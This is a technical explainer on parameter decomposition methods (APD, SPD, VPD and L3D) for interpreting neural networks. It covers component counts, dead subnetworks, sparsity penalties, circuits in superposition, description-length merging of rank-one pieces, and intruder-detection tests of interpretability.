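Chrisman and colleagues tested what happens when a decomposition has too few components. They used their toy network that squares each of its five inputs. It has four hidden layers of ten neurons, and they expected it to contain one circuit per input. They ran L3D on it with 3, 5, 10 or 15 subnetworks, keeping the rank at one.

With three subnetworks, each L3D subnetwork still represented a single input, so two of the five inputs had no subnetwork. As the number of subnetworks rose, the gradient error fell and each subnetwork stayed specific to one input, but a few more subnetworks were dead.

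The sweep changed the number of active subnetworks as well as the capacity, because L3D's top-k setting is a fraction, which Chrisman and colleagues kept at 10 per cent throughout. Each subnetwork has one activation per sample, and L3D keeps the strongest 10 per cent of all the activations in a batch of 32 samples.

| Subnetworks | Activations per batch | Kept per batch | Kept per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
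| 3 | 96 | About 10 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 160 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 320 | 32 | 1 |
| 15 | 480 | 48 | 1.5 |

Going from 3 to 15 subnetworks therefore also raised the number of active subnetworks fivefold, and either increase could have lowered the error. A cleaner test would reduce the percentage kept as the total number of subnetworks rises, so that L3D always keeps the same number per sample.

The separate run with five rank-two subnetworks was also limited to half a subnetwork per sample, and had an error of 32 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues suggest keeping at least 20 per cent of the five, or one per sample.

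If every sample needed one subnetwork and all the gradients were equally large, L3D could rebuild only half of them, and the error over the batch would be 71 per cent (√½). The actual error was much lower, partly because top-k drops the weakest activations first and many samples need no subnetwork. If the stated sparsity of 0.05 means that each input is active on 5 per cent of samples, a batch contains about eight active inputs. The reference outputs also affect the gradients and add about eight more. Keeping sixteen activations would then be just enough on average and too few in busier batches, so the limit is a plausible cause of the error but may not be the only one.

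APD, SPD and VPD can't leave a job out, because their pieces have to add up to the original weights. If the capacity is too small, jobs share pieces instead. In the pentagon network, two rank-one pieces are enough to rebuild the 2-by-5 matrix exactly, but the network would need both of them for almost any input. With five pieces, it needs only one for each input feature that is present. The weight error is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to detect that the capacity is too small, and a more useful warning sign is that every piece is alive.

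### Spare and dead components

Having exactly as many components as circuits can also make training harder. On the network with six groups of inputs, L3D often got stuck in local minima (solutions that no small change improves, even though better ones exist) when it had no spare subnetworks. Chrisman and colleagues compare this to training sparse autoencoders, where extra capacity also makes learning easier, even if it ends up unused.

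A crude calculation suggests why. Suppose each piece starts at random and settles on the nearest job. With five pieces and five jobs, the chance that every job gets a piece is about 4 per cent. With 20 pieces, it is about 94 per cent. The real difference is smaller because training can also move a piece from one job to another, though it may have to pass through worse solutions to do so.

SPD found the five columns of the pentagon network with 15 more subcomponents than it needed. Bushnaq and colleagues also gave two of their larger toy networks spare subcomponents, allowing 400 per matrix for a network with 100 inputs and 500 per matrix for one with 102. The results on those two networks still depended on the random starting point, so spare subcomponents don't guarantee a good solution.

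Dead subnetworks can also be a sign of poor training. In L3D's decomposition of part of the MobileNetV3-small image classifier, about 40 per cent of the subnetworks were dead, but the gradient error was still 23 per cent. L3D trains only the subnetworks that top-k selects, so one that is no longer selected has no direct way to improve. Chrisman and colleagues suggest adding a training term, borrowed from work on sparse autoencoders, that might reduce both the number of dead subnetworks and the error. They suspect that 100 subnetworks were too few for the story-writing model, where the error was 40 per cent.

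### Why extra pieces should not cause feature splitting

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders usually produce more pieces when they are allowed more. A transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer using a much wider layer in which only a few units, called latents, are active at once. In an example from Bushnaq and colleagues, the original layer performs a single linear operation, yet a transcoder can keep adding latents for ever narrower sets of inputs. Each addition can improve its reconstruction or reduce the number of latents active at once.

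Methods that require unused pieces to be removable in any combination should resist this. Take a layer that passes two numbers through unchanged, so its weight matrix is the 2-by-2 identity. Two rank-one pieces are enough to describe it, and the network needs both on almost every input. A decomposition could try to reduce the active number to one as follows:

1. It creates ten rank-one pieces, each of which reads and writes along one of ten directions spaced 18 degrees apart.
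2. For an input along one of these directions, it marks only the matching piece as important. That piece alone gives exactly the right output.
3. The ten pieces add up to five times the identity, so it adds a correction equal to minus four times the identity. The weights now add up correctly, and it never marks the correction as important.
4. A test that switches off all the unimportant pieces together finds no error, because only the matching piece is left.
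5. A test that tries other combinations finds large errors. With the correction off and the other nine pieces at half strength, the output is three times too large. With the correction on and the nine pieces off, the output is three times too large and points the wrong way.

If the test draws every strength at random between 0 and 1, the errors cancel on average, but on a single draw the error is typically about 1.3 times the size of the correct output. To avoid these errors, the decomposition would have to mark nearly all the pieces as important on nearly every input, which would give the ten narrow pieces a much higher penalty than the original two.

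The rule also discourages simpler tricks. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if two pieces cancel each other, the network may work with both removed but not with only one removed, so both count as important. Cutting a useful piece in half also raises the penalty, because the network needs both halves.

This last point makes SPD's penalty different from a penalty on activations. If a sparse autoencoder's penalty squares the activations, a feature with activation 1 adds 1, while two copies with activation 0.5 add 0.25 each, so splitting halves the penalty. In SPD, the two halves would each have an importance of about 1, so splitting would double the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is why SPD works even when its penalty uses a power above one.

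The argument depends on the training tests finding the harmful combinations. Adversarial masks can still break the VPD decomposition, so it was worth checking whether extra capacity leads to splitting in practice.

### VPD's capacity sweep

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition of their language model with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it activated at least once per million tokens. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive in every run.

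| Capacity | Subcomponents allowed | Share alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 19,456 | 33–36% |
| 1× | 38,912 | 17–18% |
| 2× | 77,824 | 8–9% |
| 4× | 155,648 | 4–4.5% |

Reconstruction and the number of active components also stayed roughly constant, so the low count didn't come from a worse decomposition. For comparison, the researchers trained two kinds of transcoder, one that handled each layer separately and one in which each latent could write to several layers. They trained both kinds with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, and nearly all the latents were alive at both sizes. A check of the latents' directions confirmed that the larger dictionaries were splitting existing features rather than finding new ones.

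Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a smaller language model trained on simple stories. This is good evidence that spare capacity alone does not cause splitting. It is weaker evidence that the method finds the right subcomponents, because two runs could have the same number of live subcomponents but divide the weights differently.

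The sweep also provides little evidence about having too few subcomponents, because even the smallest run had almost three times as many as were alive. A run with 5,000 would show whether VPD combines jobs in one subcomponent, puts more into its remainder or reconstructs the model less accurately. The main drawback of having too many is memory use. The largest run stored about 485 million numbers to describe about 28 million weights.

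### Live and active subcomponents in each layer

The main VPD decomposition allowed the same number of subcomponents in each layer, but the layers used very different shares of them.

| Layer | Allowed | Alive | Share alive | Active per position | Active as share of alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 38% | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 9% | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 20% | 49.5 | 2.5% |
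| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 36% | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 26% | 205.0 | 2.1% |

Layers 0 and 3 have similar numbers of live subcomponents, but about twice as many are active at a typical position in layer 3. The number of live subcomponents therefore doesn't determine how many are active at once. Layer 0 has many subcomponents that are rarely active, as one might expect if many of them respond to particular words.

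A user who needs to save memory could run the method once, count the live subcomponents in each matrix and use those counts to set the allowances for a second run. Allowing twice the live count in each layer would take 19,944 subcomponents, about half the original number.

The total of 9,972 is higher than in the sweep, where no more than 7,000 were alive at the same capacity, but the two counts use different thresholds. In the table, a subcomponent is alive if its average causal importance is above one in a million, while in the sweep it must activate at least once per million tokens.

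The counts differ despite the similar thresholds, probably because the sweep counted an activation only when importance passed some cut-off above zero. If any importance above zero had counted, the sweep would have had to give the higher count. Importance can't exceed 1, so an average above one in a million requires a nonzero value on more than one token in a million. Bushnaq and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.1 elsewhere to remove weak values, and a similar one could explain the gap, although the sweep's runs may also have differed in other ways. Counts of live pieces from different papers or experiments are therefore hard to compare unless each source gives its threshold and defines an activation.

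### Choosing the active number with top-k or a penalty

APD and L3D require the user to set the average number of active components. This makes it easy to control, but the right value depends on how many jobs the network does at once, which the user usually doesn't know before decomposing the network. Bushnaq and colleagues report in the SPD work that APD's results were very sensitive to this choice, even on toy networks.

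SPD and VPD penalize causal importance instead. The user chooses the strength of the penalty, and training determines how many subcomponents are active on each input. One input can use 5 and another 50, with no fixed total for the batch.

The two approaches also train unused components differently. With top-k, only the selected components are trained on a given input, and a small change in a score can move a component in or out of the selected set. SPD leaves unimportant subcomponents partly on at random, so training continues to update them and can correct mistakes. APD also ranks its components by gradient-based estimates of their effect. If an estimate is wrong, APD selects the wrong component and trains it to do what another component should have done.

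Bushnaq and colleagues say the exact strength of the penalty matters much less than the exact value of k. They argue that any strength above zero would be enough if training had no random noise, computers stored numbers exactly and inactive parts of the network had no effect on the output. Real networks don't meet these conditions. The strengths used on SPD's toy networks ranged from 0.000005 to 0.003, so users still have to search for a suitable value, though the range is partly due to differences in the penalty formula.

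### One hundred functions and 50 neurons

The clearest comparison between top-k and a penalty comes from a toy network that Braun and colleagues introduced and Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed again. It has 100 inputs, each active 1 per cent of the time with a value between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, the network has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), which doubles positive values and leaves negative ones unchanged.

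A fixed random matrix turns the inputs into a vector of 1,000 numbers. An input matrix feeds this vector into 50 neurons, an output matrix adds the neurons' results back to the vector, and another fixed matrix reads off the 100 outputs. The network could compute 50 of the functions with one neuron each and ignore the other 50, but it reaches a lower loss by using several neurons for each function and sharing them between functions. According to the title of a 2025 post by Jai Bhagat and others, to which Bushnaq and colleagues refer readers, this is probably not computation in superposition.

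For the input matrix, both methods found 100 components, one for each input. When a single input was switched on, only its own SPD component became important. Each neuron's contribution to a function was calculated as the weight from the input to the neuron multiplied by the weight from the neuron to the matching output. Individual SPD components closely reproduced these contributions for all 100 functions.

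APD split the output matrix into 100 parts, while SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that seem to form one component of rank 50. Many of the 50 were important at the same time even when only one input was active, as expected if they jointly carry everything from the neurons back to the vector.

Bushnaq and colleagues blame APD's answer on a badly chosen k, which could have this effect if, for example, a user set k to one because one of the 100 inputs is active on average. SPD's description uses two components for that input, one to feed it into the neurons and a shared one to carry the result out. With k set to one, APD has to put part of the output matrix into each input's own component. Raising k to two would make room for the shared component, but the user would have to know in advance that it exists.

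SPD's description has many more active parts than APD's if one counts subcomponents. For a single active input, SPD's description needs one subcomponent of the input matrix and up to 50 of the output matrix, while APD's needs one component per matrix. SPD keeps the 50 for the same reason as in the identity-matrix example. If the 100 inputs' patterns in the neurons were spread evenly over 50 dimensions, splitting the output matrix into 100 pieces, one per input, would leave each piece with only half of its input's signal.

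Bushnaq and colleagues had not known which answer to expect for the output matrix. They prefer SPD's because its neuron contributions match the original network's more closely, with less shrinkage, and because some of APD's components partly represented a second input. They also say SPD's answer fits unpublished theoretical work better. The first two reasons show that SPD's decomposition is cleaner overall, but the more direct evidence for a shared component is that many of the 50 output subcomponents were important whichever input was active.

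### When the penalty is too weak or too strong

Bushnaq and colleagues also varied the strength of SPD's penalty on this network. With too weak a penalty, SPD marked many subcomponents of the input matrix as important for a single input, although one was enough. When the penalty was too strong, importance values that should have been 1 were far lower, and the output errors became large. The strong penalty also split the output matrix into about 100 subcomponents, so too strong a penalty can produce almost the same count as a badly chosen k.

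A simplified calculation shows how the penalty reduces importance. Suppose one subcomponent adds an amount s to the output and has importance g. SPD multiplies it by a random number between g and 1, so the average squared error is s²(1 − g)²/3. If the penalty is βg, the total is smallest when

g = 1 − 1.5β/s²

or when g = 0, if the formula gives a negative number.

| Penalty strength (β) | Importance when s = 1 | Importance when s = 0.1 |
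|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0 |

The strength of the penalty therefore determines how small a contribution can be before the method treats it as inactive. In the middle row, SPD leaves the large contribution unchanged but can weaken the small one by almost half. A user who wants a short description may accept this, but someone looking for weak or unusual behaviour needs a lower penalty.

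Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several checks. At least some importance values should reach 1 on most inputs, and if they don't, the penalty is probably too strong. The loss in performance should be negligible. The decomposition should recover any parts of the network the user already understands. For example, the matrix that turns words into vectors should have one component for each vocabulary entry. If the user doesn't know any parts in advance, they can insert an identity matrix and see whether the method recovers it as one high-rank component.

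The number of active components also depends on which ablations the description must stay accurate under. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of VPD subcomponents that could predict a closing angle bracket in a short mathematical expression. Fourteen were enough when all the others were turned off, but the prediction failed completely when the strengths of the others were chosen adversarially. When the model was predicting the same bracket two tokens earlier in the expression, a search that included adversarial ablations kept 162 subcomponents. The 14 subcomponents show some of the main steps, but the model's computation involves many more.

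Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training future versions to rank subcomponents by how much accuracy each one adds. A user could then choose between a short, approximate description and a longer, more accurate one without training a new decomposition for each.

### How many circuits a layer can hold

The useful number of components also depends on how many separate circuits a network can run before they interfere too much with one another. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a one-layer network that takes m yes-or-no features and computes, within a small error, whether both features in each pair are present. It uses roughly m^(2/3) neurons. For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs and the formula gives 100 neurons, but it leaves out constants and logarithmic factors that could make the real number much larger.

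Hänni and colleagues also built deep networks of width d that imitate sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5, which is about 21,000 when d is 768. These networks need extra layers that correct errors before they build up.

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea from logical operations to small neural networks. They concluded that the number of small networks that fit inside a large one grows with the large network's number of weights, not its number of neurons. Although a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, in their construction it can't perform more separate operations than it has weights. The large network's weights are also the sum of the weights for each small network, the structure that parameter decomposition is meant to recover.

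Their calculation of how errors build up over several layers turned out to be wrong. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, give a corrected construction. In a network with D neurons per layer, the greatest number of circuits is approximately

T = D²/(z²d²)

where d is the number of neurons per layer in each circuit and z is the number of circuits active at once. Each circuit adds a piece of rank at most d to each large weight matrix, so d also limits the rank. The formula uses width, however, so a wide circuit counts as wide even if its weights have low rank.

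The table applies the formula to a layer of 768 neurons. The second column gives each circuit its own neurons, with no sharing.

| Circuit width | No sharing | One active at once | Four active at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 192 | 36,864 | 2,304 |
| 8 | 96 | 9,216 | 576 |
| 16 | 48 | 2,304 | 144 |
| 32 | 24 | 576 | 36 |

Doubling either the width of the circuits or the number active at once reduces the number of circuits that fit to a quarter. These figures again leave out constants and logarithmic factors. At these limits, worst-case interference is roughly as large as the signal, so a network that has to work reliably would hold fewer circuits.

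Most of the interference comes from circuits that are supposed to be inactive. They share neurons with active circuits, so some of the active circuits' signal leaks into them. Their weights pass the leak on to the next layer, where it returns to the active circuits as noise. Linsefors and Bushnaq reduce this noise by copying each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network, while never letting two circuits share more than one. This rule limits the number of copies. *Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up, uses six, the most the rule allows at the chosen network size.

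The noise first appears in the second layer, so it doesn't affect networks with only one computing layer, such as several of the toy networks used to test L3D and SPD. A decomposition method that separates the circuits cleanly in these networks may work less well in a deep network.

The theory also gives a reason to expect dead pieces in VPD. Its 38,912 subcomponents contain more than four times as many numbers as the weights they describe, so they couldn't all be independent circuits with freely chosen weights. This comparison doesn't give a usable limit for one matrix, because some pieces contain much less information than others. In the pentagon network, for instance, each piece is zero outside one column. Bushnaq and Mendel caution that real networks probably don't follow their construction exactly, and that nobody knows whether real data leads networks to learn circuits that are active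 so rarely.

Interference also matters when choosing how many components may be active, because every inactive circuit can slightly change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues advise estimating the size of this noise and making sure that the output error is no larger than the noise could cause.

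## Merging rank-one pieces into larger components

SPD and VPD produce rank-one pieces that each belong to a single weight matrix, but one function may need several of them. If the network always uses certain pieces together, none of them has a separate function, so it makes sense to merge them. The 50 noisy-looking pieces of the rank-50 output matrix are an example.

Some computations also span several layers. In the two-layer version of the same toy network, Bushnaq and colleagues found 100 pieces in each layer's input matrix, one for each of the 100 functions. The two pieces for each function belong together, which gives 100 components. In the three-layer version, each of the 102 functions had three pieces.

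A component's rank is then calculated from the results of the analysis rather than set in advance. To calculate it, one sums the component's pieces within each matrix, finds the rank of each sum, and adds those ranks together. In the two-layer network, each function's input component has a total rank of two, one per layer, and the shared output component has a total rank of 50, 25 per layer.

In a language model, two pieces rarely have exactly the same uses. They might share 80 per cent of their uses, and the user needs a rule for deciding whether that is enough to merge the pieces.

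### Description length

The usual rule is minimum description length, which treats the shortest description of the data as the best one. (VPD's frequency penalty has a similar rationale.) In the appendix to the APD paper, Braun and colleagues work out a version for parameter decomposition by counting the bits needed to state each component's attribution, its estimated effect on the output, for one input.

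Suppose there are C components and each attribution takes α bits. A dense code lists every attribution in a fixed order, including the zeros, and takes Cα bits. A sparse code lists only the components in use and has to name each one, which takes log₂ C bits. If L0 components are in use, the total is

L0 × (log₂ C + α)

With 1,000 components, ten of them in use, and 8 bits per attribution, the dense code takes 8,000 bits and the sparse code about 180. The dense code is shorter only when more than about 445 components are in use.

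The sparse code wastes bits on pieces that always occur together. Two such pieces take 2 log₂ C + 2α bits separately, but only log₂ C + 2α as one component, because one index identifies both. Braun and colleagues therefore use a sparse code to identify which components are in use and a dense code within each component. A component of total rank r then takes log₂ C + αr bits whenever it is in use.

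A few large components take less information to name but more to describe than many small ones. The table shows a hypothetical network that has 1,000 rank-one pieces and always uses them in fixed groups of five, four groups at a time. In the third row, each component combines 20 unrelated groups, and the four groups in use belong to different components.

| Components | In use | Naming cost | Describing cost | Total at α = 5 |
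|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of rank 1 | 20 | 199 | 20α | 299 |
| 200 of rank 5 | 4 | 31 | 20α | 131 |
| 10 of rank 100 | 4 | 13 | 400α | 2,013 |
| 1 of rank 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1,000α | 5,000 |

The correct grouping has the lowest penalty at α = 5. If α is zero, description adds no penalty, and the lowest total comes from merging everything back into the original network. As α grows, pieces must overlap more to be worth merging, until only those that coincide perfectly are.

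APD's top-k rule and its penalty on singular values are trainable substitutes for the two parts of this cost.

### VPD's clustering procedure

In the VPD work, Bushnaq and colleagues apply almost the same formula after training, to pieces that already exist. For k groups, the cost is

Cost = Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of positions in the text at which group i is in use and rᵢ is its rank.

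Here α is a weight that the user chooses, not a number of bits. Bushnaq and colleagues explain it by imagining two recipients. One receives descriptions of a whole dataset, so the sender can transmit all the components once and then only name them. The other receives the description of a single position and needs the weights of every component used there, which take up space in proportion to the component's rank. A high α makes the second recipient, who resembles a person trying to understand one prediction, matter more.

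The procedure has six steps:

1. Round each causal importance value to 0 or 1. By default, anything above 0.01 becomes 1.
2. Put every subcomponent in a group of its own. From here on, a group counts as in use wherever at least one of its members is.
3. Count how often each group is in use and how often each pair of groups is in use together.
4. Calculate how much merging each pair would change the cost, and rank the pairs from best to worst.
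5. Pick a pair at random, with a strong preference for the best ones, and merge it. Then return to step 3.
6. Continue until only one group is left, then go back to the point at which further merging began to raise the cost.

Step 5 chooses a pair at random, favouring higher-ranked pairs, because always taking the best pair could lead to a poor grouping. A merge that looks good early on can rule out a better one later. The probability of choosing a pair is multiplied by e^(−0.2) with each place down the ranking, a drop of about 18 per cent. The best pair has about an 18 per cent chance of being chosen, and the top five together have about a 63 per cent chance. Two runs can therefore produce different groups.

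The change in cost in step 4 is

Δ = (S − sᵢ − sⱼ) log₂((k − 1)/k) + sₘ log₂(k − 1) − (sᵢ + sⱼ) log₂ k + α(sₘ(rᵢ + rⱼ) − sᵢrᵢ − sⱼrⱼ)

S is the total number of uses across all groups, and sₘ is the number of positions at which the merged group would be used. The first term is the length saved in naming all the other groups, since names get slightly shorter when there is one fewer group. The next two terms give the change in the length needed to name the pair itself, and the last gives the change in the length needed to describe it.

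Bushnaq and colleagues write sₘ with the same symbol they use for the number of joint uses, but here it must mean the number of positions where either group is in use. If it counted only joint uses, every merge would lower the quantity being minimized, and the procedure would never stop on its own.

The formula also assumes that the rank of a merged group is the sum of its parts' ranks. The sum is too high for two pieces of the same matrix that share a read or write direction. Rank is also a rough measure of size. In the VPD language model, a piece of a feed-forward matrix contains two and a half times as many numbers as a piece of an attention matrix, but both count as rank one.

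### An example with 1,000 pieces

Take 1,000 rank-one pieces that are each in use at 100 positions. Naming one of them takes log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits.

Suppose two of these pieces are always active at the same 100 positions. Separately, they take 200 × (9.97 + α) = 1,993 + 200α bits. Merged into one rank-two component, they take 100 × (9.96 + 2α) = 996 + 200α bits. Merging therefore saves 997 bits whatever the value of α.

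Now suppose the two pieces share only half of their uses. They fire together at 50 positions and each fires alone at another 50, so the merged group is in use at 150 positions.

| | Naming cost | Describing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate pieces | 1,993 | 200α |
| One merged component | 1,495 | 300α |

Merging saves about 498 bits on naming but adds 100α bits to the description, which now includes both pieces at the 100 positions where the network needs only one. Merging therefore reduces the total number of bits only when α is below about 4.98.

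Bushnaq and colleagues give a general rule for two equally common rank-one pieces. If c is the share of one piece's uses at which the other is also in use, merging lowers the cost when

α < (c/(1 − c)) × (log₂ k)/2

This rule leaves out the saving on the names of the other groups. Each of those names becomes 0.0014 bits shorter, and the other 998 pieces are used 99,800 times in total, so the total saving is 144 bits. Including it moves the flip point from 4.98 to 6.43. The table gives both versions for other degrees of overlap.

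| Shared uses | α at the flip, simple rule | α at the flip, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 75% | 14.9 | 17.8 |
| 90% | 44.8 | 52.1 |
| 100% | Always merge | Always merge |

The easiest way to choose α is to decide how much overlap should justify a merge and use the corresponding value. To merge only pieces that share at least 90 per cent of their uses, one would set α to about 50. The right value also depends on the number of groups. With 9,972 pieces, as in the main VPD decomposition, the merge decision for pieces that share half their uses flips at an α of 6.6 under the simple rule, instead of 5.0.

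The first row of the table shows a flaw in the cost formula. At a low enough α, the formula favours merging two pieces that are never used together, because the merge shortens the names of the other components. The effect is stronger for rare pieces because they add little to the describing cost. At α = 5, the formula would favour merging two pieces with 14 uses each even if they were never used together. A user should therefore check that the pieces in any rare group are actually used together. Giving common components shorter names would reduce the problem, since removing a rare component's name would then save very little.

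Two pieces may also be better left separate when one is used much more often than the other. Suppose one piece is used at 100 positions and another at ten of the same positions. The second is never used without the first, but merging them would add it to the description at 90 positions where it isn't needed. By the full formula, they should stay separate if α is above 2.7. This makes sense because a general-purpose piece may accompany many specialised ones that do different jobs.

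### How well merging has worked

In the SPD work, Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the toy networks' pieces by eye. They said larger models would need an explicit clustering method and suggested basing it on APD's coding schemes.

Bushnaq and colleagues built that method for VPD but rarely used merged components in their analyses, because most subcomponents of the language model were interpretable on their own. For the same reason, they did not tune α carefully, and they warn that their groups may not be the best possible.

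Merging also did little to make the results more reproducible. The model was decomposed twice from different random starting points, and each piece was matched with the most similar piece from the other run. The similarities, where 1 would mean identical directions, averaged 0.28 for rank-one pieces and 0.32 for merged components. Untrained rank-one pieces averaged only 0.01, so the trained runs had something in common, but the similarities are too low to suggest that VPD finds the same components every time.

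The procedure can miss pieces that work together at different positions. An induction head, for example, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Its query piece acts at the current position and its key piece at an earlier one, so VPD may never count them as in use together, even if neither works without the other.

*Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, by Mayner, tests whether joint use is the right thing to measure. It is an undated, informal report on the website of Goodfire, the company behind VPD, so it isn't an independent check. It compares ten ways of scoring pairs on 20 toy decompositions with known components. In the table, 1 means the groups match the known components perfectly, and 0 means they match no better than chance.

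| Basis for grouping | Match with known components |
|---|---|
| Joint use, importance values not rounded | 0.99 |
| Joint use, rounded at 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Joint use, rounded at 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Best measure based on gradients | 0.25 |

VPD's default threshold of 0.01 had the lowest score of the three versions of joint use. The size of the shortfall is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.68, but a higher threshold seems safer. Mayner gave every method the correct number of components, so the scores don't measure how well α or the stopping rule would have found that number.

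Merging by joint use can also fail completely, because it relies on the causal importance values. On 27 other decompositions, which Mayner constructed with known groups, these values carried no information about the grouping. Joint use did no better than chance there, while a gradient-based measure scored 0.36.

Mayner also grouped the pieces of VPD's 67-million-parameter language model. Using 1,024 groups worked best on average among the four group counts with valid results, which ranged from 512 to 4,096. At that count, groups based on joint use preserved the model's predictions better than groups based on gradients. In one test, the model had to continue "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". The relevant joint-use groups restored 99.9 per cent of the model's preference for that word, while the gradient-based groups restored almost none of it.

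However, removing the joint-use groups also hurt the model's performance on unrelated text more. These groups may contain more of the model's machinery, which would explain part of their advantage. The comparison covered only different ways of merging, so we can't infer from it whether merged components are better than separate pieces.

### Whether to merge at all

The best argument for merging is that some mechanisms are too big for a single rank-one piece. Braun and colleagues expect networks to contain mechanisms that work on several dimensions at once or span several layers, and the separate pieces of such a mechanism may look like noise. Merging also shortens explanations. In the network with fixed groups of five, an explanation of one prediction would list four components instead of 20.

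Merging is also unlikely to make a decomposition less robust, since it only removes possible ablations. VPD's training tests the pieces separately, which is stricter than necessary for pieces the user will later merge. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that grouping during training might therefore shorten descriptions, although they don't know how much the extra strictness matters in practice.

On the other hand, merging adds at least one setting, α, and produces larger components to interpret. The half-overlapping pair would become a rank-two component, and one of its halves would be irrelevant at two-thirds of the positions where the component is in use. A merged component also lacks the single read direction and single write direction that make a rank-one piece convenient to interpret.

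An alternative is to leave the pieces separate and map the connections between them, as Cao and colleagues do with their own rank-one method. They score the link from one piece to a later one by multiplying two factors. The first is the average strength of the earlier piece's output, counted only where the later piece is active. The second is the dot product of the direction the earlier piece writes and the direction the later one reads. A high score means that the two pieces are active on the same data and that the later one can read what the earlier one writes.

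Researchers used these scores to trace how GPT-2 small names the recipient in a sentence about two people. A layer 3 piece that detects repeated names and a layer 5 induction piece both feed into a layer 8 piece that steers attention away from the repeated name. Merging them into a single component would hide this sequence. A map of connections is therefore more informative when pieces do different steps of a task, while merging suits pieces that have no separate function.

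VPD merges pieces only after training, so users can keep the original pieces and merge them again with a different α without training a new decomposition.

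## Comparing settings and checking that the components can be interpreted

A decomposition with a lower reconstruction error is not always easier to interpret. Chrisman and colleagues used L3D to split parts of two real models into 100 subnetworks each. The gradient error was 40 per cent for the story-writing model and 23 per cent for the image classifier, but the story-writing model's subnetworks were easier to understand.

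To interpret the subnetworks, the researchers took 10,000 new texts or images and found the ones each subnetwork affected most. They also calculated which output scores would change fastest if the weights moved along the subnetwork. For one language subnetwork, the five most affected texts all ended in "Thank", and the most affected next word was always "you". Another most affected the prediction of "a" after "Once upon". A third most affected predictions such as "head" after "shook his" and "other" after "looked at each".

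Some subnetworks were harder to interpret. L3D used one of them on 41 per cent of samples. Its top texts were mostly about playing in the park, but the words it affected most were common ones such as "and", "with" and "to", so its function is hard to identify. Chrisman and colleagues still picked it as one of their ten favourites.

In the image classifier, some subnetworks picked out animal faces, colours, backgrounds or objects, but many had no obvious theme. The researchers suspect that these respond to shapes that are hard to spot in whole images, and that highlighting the relevant pixels might help. Dead subnetworks may also have contributed. About 40 of the 100 were dead, but L3D still kept an average of ten per image, so the other 60 were each used on an average of about 17 per cent of images, compared with 10 per cent if all 100 had been alive.

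These results don't establish a trade-off between error and interpretability. They come from one run on each of two very different models, and Chrisman and colleagues did little tuning and chose the block, the number of subnetworks and the rank more or less arbitrarily. They judged interpretability by eye and say that most of the language subnetworks made sense, but they did not score them, and they could have found ten good examples among 100 even if the other 90 were unreadable.

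They did not test the language and image subnetworks by changing the models' weights either, although they had done this with toy networks. In the five-input superposition network, moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the matching output, and moving them far enough switched off that subnetwork's computation. In the squaring network, large moves also began to affect other outputs, but much less than the matching one.

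### The intruder test

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD's subcomponents more systematically with intruder detection. An AI judge receives several examples on which a subcomponent is active and one intruder on which it isn't, and has to identify the intruder. This should be easier if the active examples share a clear theme. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, which implies four active examples and one intruder.

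The scores depended heavily on what counted as active. They were much better when the researchers counted only causal importance values above 0.1 than when they counted every value above zero. At the 0.1 threshold, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of transcoders that had learned to imitate each layer's output, which is the usual way to train them. They scored better than transcoders that had learned to match the model's final output. (The researchers plot the scores but give no figures in the text.)

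Bushnaq and colleagues justify the threshold by noting that dropping the weaker values raises the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. That is reasonable, but a user should then count active subcomponents with the same threshold. The average of 205 active subcomponents per position includes every value above zero, so it includes the weak activations that made the examples harder to interpret.

The test can detect some pieces that do two jobs. If both jobs are equally common, there is a 50 per cent chance that three of the four genuine examples will come from one job and the fourth from the other. The judge may then mistake the fourth for the intruder.

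However, a shared theme describes when a piece is active, not what it does. A judge may also miss themes that are not about meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues had an AI model label about 10,000 subcomponents, showing it up to 30 examples of each. It missed that two query subcomponents responded mostly to tokens just after the start of a text. Other subcomponents had simpler patterns, such as a key subcomponent that responded to "it" and a value subcomponent that responded to conjunctions like "and", "or" and "but".

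The good scores also may not carry over to larger models, since Cao and colleagues got only a chance-level result with VPD on Gemma-2-2B.

### Comparing VPD with transcoders

Pieces can be easy to interpret and still leave out much of what a model does. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replaced all four feed-forward layers of their language model with versions that used only the active pieces, and measured how much the cross-entropy loss rose. They compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, as in the capacity sweep.

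Such a comparison should hold the amount of active machinery constant, but the pieces differ in size. In this model, they contain the following amounts (leaving out biases):

| Piece | What it contains | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer latent | One read and one write direction | 1,536 |
| Cross-layer latent that writes to four layers | One read and four write directions | 3,840 |
| VPD subcomponent of a feed-forward matrix | One read and one write direction, one of them four times as long | 3,840 |

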